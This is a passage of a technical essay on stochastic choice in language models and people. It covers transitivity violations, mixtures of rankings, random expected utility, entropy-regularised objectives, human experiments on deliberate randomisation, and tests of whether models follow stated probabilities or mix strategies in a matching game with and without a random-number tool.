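|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | C, 55% |
| C | A | 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | A, 55% |
| B | A | 0.8 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.6 | B, 65% |

A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, although the scores never change. In each of the fixed-order tests, the same item of a pair always came first, so a position effect could produce violations. Averaging the two orders would remove the effect of a constant bonus, because the average frequency would depend only on the gap between the scores. The first test did average them, but it also pooled the four wordings. A test that fixed the wording and averaged the two orders would rule out both position effects and pooled wordings as explanations, but all the fixed-wording results that Chawla and colleagues list use one order at a time.

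The labels raise a similar problem. According to the paper's pseudocode, the program drew random letters for the options once per pair and kept them for every wording and order. If a model favours certain letters, this would shift its choices in some pairs but not others. The researchers acknowledge that one could also repeat the test with fixed labels, but they did not.

### Mixtures of rankings

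Several consistent rankings can together produce inconsistent choices. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability before each choice: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. A is above B in the first and third rankings, B is above C in the first and second, and C is above A in the second and third. The model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two-thirds, so its majority choices form a cycle. The same can happen in elections, where it is called Condorcet's paradox.

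Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind with up to five components, each with its own score for every item. For each choice, the model draws a component according to fixed weights. With some probability, it then picks between the two options by a fair coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Luce formula using that component's scores. The coin toss accounts for responses in which a language model doesn't commit to an option and describes its choice as random.

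The test used pairs left out of the fitting, so the mixture's extra parameters didn't automatically help it. In most cases, the mixture predicted the choice frequencies at least as well as a single Luce model, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities. This is good evidence that a single Luce model leaves out something predictable. But the test didn't include a single ranking whose noise differs between items, so the missing part may not be a second ranking.

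They summarise the weights by an effective number of rankings, the exponential of the weights' entropy. Two components with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. On the Moral Machine, the effective number bears little relation to the size of the violations:

| Model | Median excess shortfall, in percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |
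| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |

Gemma 4 violates strong stochastic transitivity more than GPT-OSS does, but the fitted mixture gives it only one ranking. OLMo 3 has an excess of 7.7 points on half-lives and also gets one ranking there. A single component of the mixture always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so several rankings can't explain these two cases. The mismatch may arise because the excess comes from fixed orders, while the researchers fitted the mixture to pooled answers, in which position effects largely cancel.

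The higher numbers are also less reliable. In tests on simulated data, the fitting method became less accurate with five components, the most it allows. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is so close to this limit that it may only mean five components were too few or that a mixture describes its choices badly. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly, including the one for Qwen 2.5 on the Moral Machine.

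Some of the components look like values. In the mixture fitted to human answers to the Moral Machine, the largest component, with a weight of 59%, favoured sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favoured sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the largest component.

But the models also seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, even though only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two components and 41st in the one with the largest weight, although Denver is 19th. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, whereas they interpret multiple rankings on moral questions as a "parliament of thoughts". The statistical method can't distinguish between the two, so the interpretation depends on the subject of the questions.

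It is also unclear when a model would draw its ranking. The researchers pooled four wordings before fitting the mixture, so a model with one ranking per wording would appear to have several. If a network answers a fixed prompt immediately, only the sampling varies between runs, and nothing in the process corresponds to drawing a ranking. It is more plausible that a model draws a ranking if its written reasoning changes from run to run. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking whether the topics of the written reasoning match the components of the mixture. They say that the choices look *as if* they came from several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

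### What do the violations rule out?

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only under further assumptions, such as noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy it. But their own mixture can produce cycles, and it is a random utility model because it amounts to a probability distribution over rankings.

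A Thurstone model with one fixed mean per option can also violate the condition if the variances differ. Let A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Pair | Gap between the means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability of the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 2.002 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.9998 |
| A over C | 1 | 2.002 | 0.69 |

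Strong stochastic transitivity would require the probability of choosing A over C to be at least 0.9998. B reliably beats C because neither option's utility varies much, but A's utility varies so much that A often loses to both.

The test is therefore evidence against models that use a single set of scores with identical noise, such as the Luce model and Case V. It isn't evidence against the model in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome its own variance, which allows violations like the one in the table. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless present that work as an example of what they are testing.

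Their model does have to satisfy a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. He and Natenzon prove that choices satisfy this condition exactly when one can write the probability of picking i over j as

F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)),

where F is an increasing function and d is a distance between the options. A larger distance makes a given difference in utility harder to detect, as with the rectangles of different shapes.

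In Thurstone's model, d is the standard deviation of the difference between two options' utilities. It behaves like a distance because the A–C difference is the sum of the A–B and B–C differences, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. If A's lead over B and B's lead over C are each at least t times the corresponding distance, then A's lead over C is at least t × (d(A, B) + d(B, C)), which is at least t × d(A, C). A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever rate is smaller. In the example with unequal variances, the smaller rate is 0.60, so the model allows A to beat C at a rate of 0.69.

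A majority cycle would violate the weaker condition. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS, which usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If those frequencies are accurate, no Thurstone model with fixed means can fit them, whatever the variances. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, and sampling error would produce some cycles among them anyway. Chawla and colleagues report no test of whether there are more cycles than a Thurstone model with unequal variances would produce.

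One could run such a test by adapting a method from *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences between films. The method compares the share of triples that form cycles in each model's answers with the share in data simulated from that model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with the same pairs and numbers of answers. Simulating from the fitted Thurstone model instead would directly test the assumptions in *Utility Engineering*.

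An overall ranking can still be useful when choices violate moderate transitivity. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences into a part that follows fixed scores and a cyclic part. Suppose the scores put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2. A cycle adds 1 to the first two gaps and subtracts 1 from the third, which leaves gaps of 2, 2 and 1. If these gaps are log-odds, A is chosen over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 73%. These choices violate both strong and moderate transitivity, but the ranking A, B, C still predicts every majority choice.

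### Testing expected utility when choices are random

Whether an agent has one utility function with noise or several utility functions also affects how to test expected-utility theory. A standard test uses a version of the Allais paradox. The agent first chooses between $100 for certain (A) and an 80% chance of $150 (B). It then chooses between a 25% chance of $100 (C) and a 20% chance of $150 (D). The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so an expected-utility maximiser that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. People often choose A and D, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

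Noisy choice with a single utility function can look like this effect. Let $100 have a utility of 10, $150 a utility of 11.25 and nothing a utility of 0. A then has an expected utility of 10 and B has 9, so a Luce agent picks A 73% of the time. C has 2.5 and D has 2.25, so the agent picks C only 56% of the time. Its utility function is the same in both choices, but it picks the riskier option more often in the second because the gap in expected utility is smaller and the noise is unchanged.

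Now suppose that the utility function varies between occasions. The utility of $100 is always 10, but the utility of $150 is below 12.5 on 73% of occasions and above it on the rest. The agent picks A over B, and C over D, whenever the utility of $150 is below 12.5, so both frequencies are 73%. In this model, known as random expected utility, a fall from 73% to 56% would be a real violation.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, regard random expected utility as a more natural extension of expected-utility theory than adding independent noise to each lottery. With independent noise, the ranking on any one occasion almost never obeys expected-utility theory, and the agent may even choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. But independent noise describes the sampler well when a language model answers with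 one letter, even if it is an unnatural theory of preference.

The recommended test works for both models. An expected-utility agent should pick A over B at least half the time if and only if it picks C over D at least half the time. An agent that picks A 73% of the time and C 56% of the time passes, but it would fail if it picked C only 44% of the time. The test also works for Thurstone models with unequal variances, because the agent still picks the option with the higher mean utility most of the time. It misses violations that never change the majority choice.

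Other economists had proposed asking for valuations instead of choices. The agent states how much money for certain would be as good as B, and then how large a prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as D. Without noise, the two amounts should be equal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that noise can make their averages differ. For example, let the utility of x dollars be √x, and let B be an 80% chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 8 and is worth $64. If noise adds 1 to the expected utility or subtracts 1 from it with equal probability, the agent states $81 or $49, which averages $65. D has an expected utility of 2, so the agent finds the prize m by solving 0.25√m = 2 ± 1. This gives $144 or $16, which averages $80. The averages differ even though the agent has a single expected-utility function.

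How often experiments with people find the common ratio effect depends heavily on the test. Across 143 earlier experiments, 79% show the effect if any fall in frequency counts. If the majority choice has to change, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In newer experiments with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the majority test finds 10% in each direction, so the effect also depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenters choose.

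A researcher who can read a language model's logits can avoid much of this difficulty. If the logits are a linear function of expected utility, the logit gap between C and D should be a quarter of the gap between A and B once the researcher corrects for option order. Comparing the two gaps tests the theory without sampling noise.

The distinction also affects the lottery results in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utilities of different options vary independently. Suppose a prize has a utility of 1 or 3 with equal probability, and a lottery gives a 50% chance of the prize and otherwise nothing, which has a utility of 0. Under random expected utility, the lottery is worth 0.5 when the prize is worth 1, and 1.5 when the prize is worth 3, so the agent always picks the prize. If the two utilities varied independently, the agent would pick the lottery a quarter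 of the time. A fit that assumes independence would therefore overestimate the gap between their mean utilities relative to their variances, and might report that an agent departs from expected utility even though it obeys it on every occasion.

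## Could a stochastic policy be maximising something after all?

An agent that picks A over B 73% of the time isn't maximising expected utility unless A and B are tied, but it may be maximising something else. If its policy is a softmax, it maximises a simple quantity exactly.

### A bonus for unpredictability

The quantity is expected utility plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Information theory measures the unpredictability of a choice by its entropy,

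H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

which is zero if the agent always picks the same option and highest if it picks every option equally often. Suppose the agent sets its choice probabilities to maximise

(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ) + T × H,

where T is a positive number that determines how much entropy is worth in units of utility.

To find the best probabilities, let qᵢ be the softmax probability of option i at temperature T. Then qᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over all the options, and taking logarithms gives uᵢ = T ln qᵢ + T ln Z. Substituting this for each utility turns the objective into

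T ln Z − T × (the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)).

The agent can't affect the first term. The sum in brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the softmax. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 and so Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0. It equals zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ. The softmax is therefore the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum value is T ln Z.

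Take utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, with T equal to 1:

| Probability of A | Expected utility | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.225 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The softmax probability of 0.731 gives the highest total, ln(1 + e), or about 1.313. Randomising can be strictly best here because entropy, unlike expected utility, isn't linear in the probabilities. Always picking A and always picking B both have zero entropy, but a fair coin toss between them has an entropy of 0.693.

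The same 73% therefore fits two descriptions. In one, the agent tries to pick the better option, but Gumbel noise of scale T sometimes makes it pick the worse one. In the other, it makes no errors and follows the best policy for an objective that rewards unpredictability. Both give a softmax on every menu, so choice frequencies cannot distinguish them.

The second description oddly implies that adding an identical bus makes the agent better off, even though it travels the same way. Picking at random between the two buses adds T ln 2 to the agent's total, a bonus that depends on how it chooses rather than on what it gets.

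### Penalties during training

Developers do train language models on an objective like this. In a common method, they reward a model for good answers but subtract a penalty if its policy moves too far from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the network from before this stage of training. If answer i earns a reward Rᵢ and the reference model gives it with probability mᵢ, the objective is

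(the sum of pᵢRᵢ) − w × (the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)),

where w is the weight of the penalty. This is the entropy objective again, with w as the temperature and Rᵢ + w ln mᵢ as the utility of answer i. The best policy makes each probability proportional to mᵢ exp(Rᵢ/w).

Suppose the reference model picks A 20% of the time and B 80%, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. With w equal to 1, the best policy gives A a weight of 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.54 and B a weight of 0.8, so it picks A about 40% of the time. A researcher who fitted the Luce model to these choices would give B the higher utility, although training rewarded only A.

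This explains why a well-trained model might still answer at random, but it doesn't give the model a preference for variety. The penalty favours closeness to the reference model, so if the reference model picked A 99.9% of the time, the penalty would push the new model towards picking A almost always. The objective also applies only during training, after which the network receives no reward for entropy. If a user then lowers the sampling temperature, the policy moves away from the training optimum, and the network does nothing to restore it.

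### Mistakes, changing tastes or a taste for mixing?

Choice frequencies can't separate the descriptions of the 73%, but the agent's attitude to being allowed to choose can. The random term in a random utility model might be a mistake, or it might be a real change in taste, as when a traveller feels like taking the bus today. Suppose the random terms average zero, and compare what the agent can expect in three situations:

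| Why the agent picks A 73% of the time | Someone assigns it A in advance | It chooses for itself | A weighted coin picks A 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Its tastes change | 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| It values entropy | 1 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

An agent that picks B by mistake would do better if someone assigned it A. An agent whose tastes change would rather choose for itself, because it can pick B when it likes B more, but it gains nothing from a coin flip that ignores its tastes. If the agent values entropy regardless of its source, the coin flip is as good as its own choice and better than getting A for certain. Offering the agent a coin flip can therefore help distinguish these explanations, which counting its choices can't do.

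### Hedging between options

Economists have proposed a more plausible reason than entropy for an agent to want to randomise. In 1985 Mark Machina noted that an agent may strictly prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one if its preferences don't obey the independence axiom. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) builds a general model from this idea. The agent considers every lottery over final outcomes that it could create by randomising among its options, and picks the best. It doesn't value randomness for its own sake, so having two identical buses to choose from is no better for it than having one.

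In a special case of the model, the agent has several utility functions and is cautious about which to trust. For each one, it works out the guaranteed sum of money that would be as good as a given lottery, and it values the lottery at the smallest of these sums.

For example, suppose the agent has two utility functions. In the first, each dollar below $40 adds 3.5 times as much utility as each dollar above $40. In the second, each dollar above $100 adds a third as much utility as each dollar below $100. Lottery A pays $40 or $160 with equal probability, and lottery B pays $100 with probability 90% and otherwise nothing.

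| Choice | Value by the first function | Value by the second function | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| B | $80 | $90 | $80 |
| A one-third of the time, otherwise B | $86.67 | $86.67 | $86.67 |
| $82 for certain | $82 | $82 | $82 |

A scores poorly on the second function and B scores poorly on the first, so mixing them protects the agent against a low score on either. The best policy picks A one-third of the time.

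This example also shows how to distinguish the model from random utility. If the agent can choose only between A and the certain $82, it always takes the $82, because giving A any probability would lower the value under the second function. Adding B to the menu raises the probability of A from 0 to one-third. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can produce it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model must violate regularity somewhere unless the agent randomises only between options it ranks equally.

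A violation of regularity doesn't prove hedging, because B might also make A look better by comparison. Not every theory of deliberate randomisation predicts a violation, either. In 2015 Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied agents that maximise expected utility minus a cost for each option that depends on its choice probability. If that cost is T × p ln p, it gives the entropy bonus, and the agent's choices follow the softmax. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that these models satisfy regularity, so testing for regularity can't distinguish them from random utility models.

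### Do people randomise on purpose?

For *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between lotteries decided by a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two, with twenty tokens worth a dollar. They paid each student for only one randomly selected round, so nobody could collect winnings from several lotteries.

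The researchers first asked the students ten questions three times each, spacing the repetitions well apart and not warning them that questions would recur. At least once, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question. Later, the researchers asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would. This time 71% varied their answers at least once. Between 33% and 48% did so on each of the four questions where neither lottery was obviously better, but almost nobody did on the other three.

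An agent can hedge by varying its answers in this way. If one of three rounds counts, an agent that answers A once and B twice gets A with probability one-third, which is the mixture the cautious agent wanted. Most students who varied their answers in consecutive rounds said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, and typically mentioned hedging or diversification. The researchers also sometimes let students pay one token to have a coin toss decide between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. An agent whose tastes merely change should never pay for the coin toss, because it already knows which lottery it prefers when it answers.

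Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the randomness was deliberate. They acknowledge that a random utility model could still explain the repeated answers if the agent's utilities changed every few seconds. It is harder to explain that way why some students chose the coin, but far fewer students did so.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that people are inconsistent mainly when two options are nearly equal in value. They point out that in the earlier experiment, the questions that produced inconsistent answers also had close expected values. The expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens on these questions, but by at least 15 on the ones where one lottery was clearly better without paying more on every face.

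In the first experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose between lotteries in 37 pairs, four times per pair. Later, the students could pick an urn for each pair. Each urn held four balls, and the proportion marked for each lottery set the probability of getting it. A student who wanted a 3-to-1 mix could therefore get it exactly in both parts, by choosing one lottery three times out of four or by picking the urn with three balls marked for that lottery.

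The students picked a mixed urn 945 times, but their four earlier choices matched the urn's proportions in only 15% of these cases. For the urns they picked, a person who tossed a coin weighted to match the urn before each choice would get an exact match about 41% of the time. In 334 of the 472 cases (71%) where a student put three balls on the lottery with the higher expected value, the student had earlier chosen that lottery all four times. Weighted coin tosses would produce this in about 32% of cases.

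When the lotteries were close in value, people were more likely to be inconsistent and more likely to pick a mixed urn. This could explain why the two behaviours go together without one causing the other. In another experiment, with 221 online participants, people took a free coin toss in 12% of the choices that offered one, and a toss that cost between 10 and 50 pence in 4.5%. Three-quarters of the participants never paid for a toss.

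Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious, and they find the earlier experiment's repetitions in a row convincing evidence of this. Their own repetitions were spaced apart, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When one lottery paid 98 tokens for certain and the other 103, only 4 of the 103 Zurich students were ever inconsistent. Noise added separately to each lottery doesn't explain this, because it should have produced many more mistakes when the difference in value was so small.

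In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested what people think of the mixtures they create. In the main version of the experiment, participants used a slider to combine two lotteries, and about half of their combinations gave some weight to both. Participants then chose between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries, and could again mix the two.

If someone created a mixture because it was the best available, they should now put all the weight on it. Adeney counted a weight of 90% or more as enough, and 14.8% of the answers met this standard. Setting both sliders at random would have met it 18.2% of the time. The 14.8% excludes people who had put all the weight on one lottery at the start or had declined to answer. Among all pairs of answers, the share was 5.9%.

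If the slider instead reflects a noisy preference, a person who first put 70% on a lottery should rank it above the mixture, and so give it more than half the weight the second time. About 76% of the answers fitted this pattern. But this pattern is easier to fit, since random answers would fit it about 60% of the time, or 69% if we keep the participants' first answers and randomise only the second. Adeney's experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a strict preference for mixing than for any particular account of noise.

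Evidence from humans suggests that some people randomise deliberately, especially when they can see that a question is being repeated, but that this accounts for a small part of their inconsistency. A language model answering the same question in 100 fresh conversations can't hedge by varying its answers across them, because it has no access to its earlier answers. To randomise deliberately, it has to do so within a single conversation.

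### Can a language model follow a stated probability?

The sampler appears to give a language model an easy way to randomise. A network that answers immediately can pick the letter J 25% of the time at temperature 1 by giving J a logit about 1.1 (ln 3) lower than the other letter's. To test whether models do this, Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100, with twelve versions of each prompt. He tested six models, three with public weights and three that he could query only through their developers' services.

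Without a tool, none of the six models followed the probabilities reliably. Gemma 4, answering immediately, chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal, in 23,040 answers across six temperatures. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tended to choose whichever letter the instruction named first, even when that letter's stated probability was 1%, in which case it still chose it in 56% of immediate answers.

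Reasoning in writing made the choices more deterministic. When the letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter after reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Qwen3.8's choice frequencies were off by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 points when it reasoned first. About two-thirds of its reasoning texts included a statement that it could not produce a random outcome, even though the sampler had drawn every token of those texts at random.

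Foster varied the temperature for immediate answers from the three open-weight models, and raising it reduced the error only sometimes. Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, but was 9.5 at 1.25. Gemma 4's error hardly changed. A higher temperature pushes every choice towards 50/50, whatever the instruction, so it can bring a model closer to one stated probability while taking it further from another.

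When the models were shown their previous choices, they failed in a different way. Their totals were close to the target, but anyone who saw the last choice could usually predict the next one. Told to choose each letter half the time in ten consecutive decisions, Gemma 4 chose each one exactly five times in all 48 sequences. When the probability was one-third, it chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. With equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions at least 80% of the time.

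### Do models mix when an opponent could exploit them?

A model that fails to follow a stated probability might still randomise in a game that calls for it. Foster used an uneven version of the matching game, in which the first player chooses Top or Bottom and the second chooses Left or Right. Top matches Left, and Bottom matches Right. At a base prize of $100, the first player earns $200 for matching on Bottom and $100 for any mismatch. The prize for matching on Top is $200, $400 or $800. The second player earns $200 for a mismatch and $100 for a match.

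In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time, even as its prize grows. The first player's probabilities have to keep the second player indifferent between Left and Right, and the second player's earnings haven't changed. The second player chooses Left less often instead. With a top prize of $800, the second player chooses Left with probability 1/8, so that the first player expects $187.50 from either action.

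The models responded to their own prize. When they reasoned first and the top prize was four times the other matching prize, they behaved as follows, both without a tool and with access to a random-number generator:

| Model | Top | Left | Top, with tool | Left, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% | 58.3% | 15.6% |
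| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 78.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 14.7% | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 73.7% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% | 52.8% | 30.6% |

People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of first players chose Top.

Gemma 4's answers varied within single prompts, and its 14.7% for Left looks close to equilibrium, but it did not try to carry out a mixture in any of the ten replies that Foster read. In these replies, five for each action, Gemma 4 was the second player. Each time it worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action. It mentioned Right's larger equilibrium probability when it chose Right, while in choosing Left it treated the two actions as equally good and broke the tie by the players' joint earnings. Its answer therefore depended on which argument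 it happened to write. The frequency of Left also responded weakly to the game, going from 16.2% to 14.7% when the top prize doubled from $400 to $800, although the equilibrium probability halves from 25% to 12.5%.

When all the matching prizes were equal, the models as first player chose Top in close to 50% of their pooled replies. As with Gemma 4's immediate answers, this came from the order in which the actions were listed. After reasoning, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The other three models each chose it in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who knew the listing order could have won nearly every round.

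These replies are also evidence that the models don't value entropy. Randomising between two actions with equal utility loses no utility, so an agent that values entropy at all should pick each half the time, however small T is, but these models barely randomised. Being listed first could add some utility, but to explain Gemma 4's choices it would have to add at least six times T.

Higher temperatures didn't move the models towards equilibrium either. Foster found that when Gemma 4 answered immediately, raising its temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased how often it chose Left with the largest prize from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium rate of 12.5%. The sampler makes a model harder to predict, but it doesn't use the payoffs, so the resulting probabilities match the equilibrium only by coincidence.

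### What changes with a random-number tool?

The tool in Foster's experiment returned a number between 0 and 1, and the model decided whether to request one and how to use it. In the stated-probability task, all six models requested a number in nearly every decision and almost always used it correctly, for instance by choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points, about what perfect randomising would give with the same number of decisions. So the models had understood the instruction but couldn't carry it out with the sampler alone.

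In the game, the models also had to decide whether randomising was worthwhile. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool in nearly every decision, and its choices came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the matching prizes were equal and it had no reason to favour an action. When the top prize was larger, it used the tool in only 7% of decisions and went back to picking Top.

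Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's habits from half of its replies and playing against the other half. Without the tool, the gain over the opponent's equilibrium earnings ranged from 16% to 56% across models. With the tool, it ranged from about 4% to 14% for four of the models and was not reliably different from zero for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

This makes it hard to see ordinary sampling as a strategy. A strategy should depend on the stated probabilities or the opponent's incentives, and the models' choices tracked these closely only when the models had a separate source of random numbers and chose to use it. Foster's result doesn't settle whether a model might prefer a mixture in an ordinary question with no opponent and no stated probability. A researcher could test this by offering the model A, B or a random draw between them, much as Agranov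 and Ortoleva did with their coin. A model that picks A 73% of the time because it prefers the mixture should choose the draw, whereas one that ranks A higher but has a noisy sampler should usually choose A.
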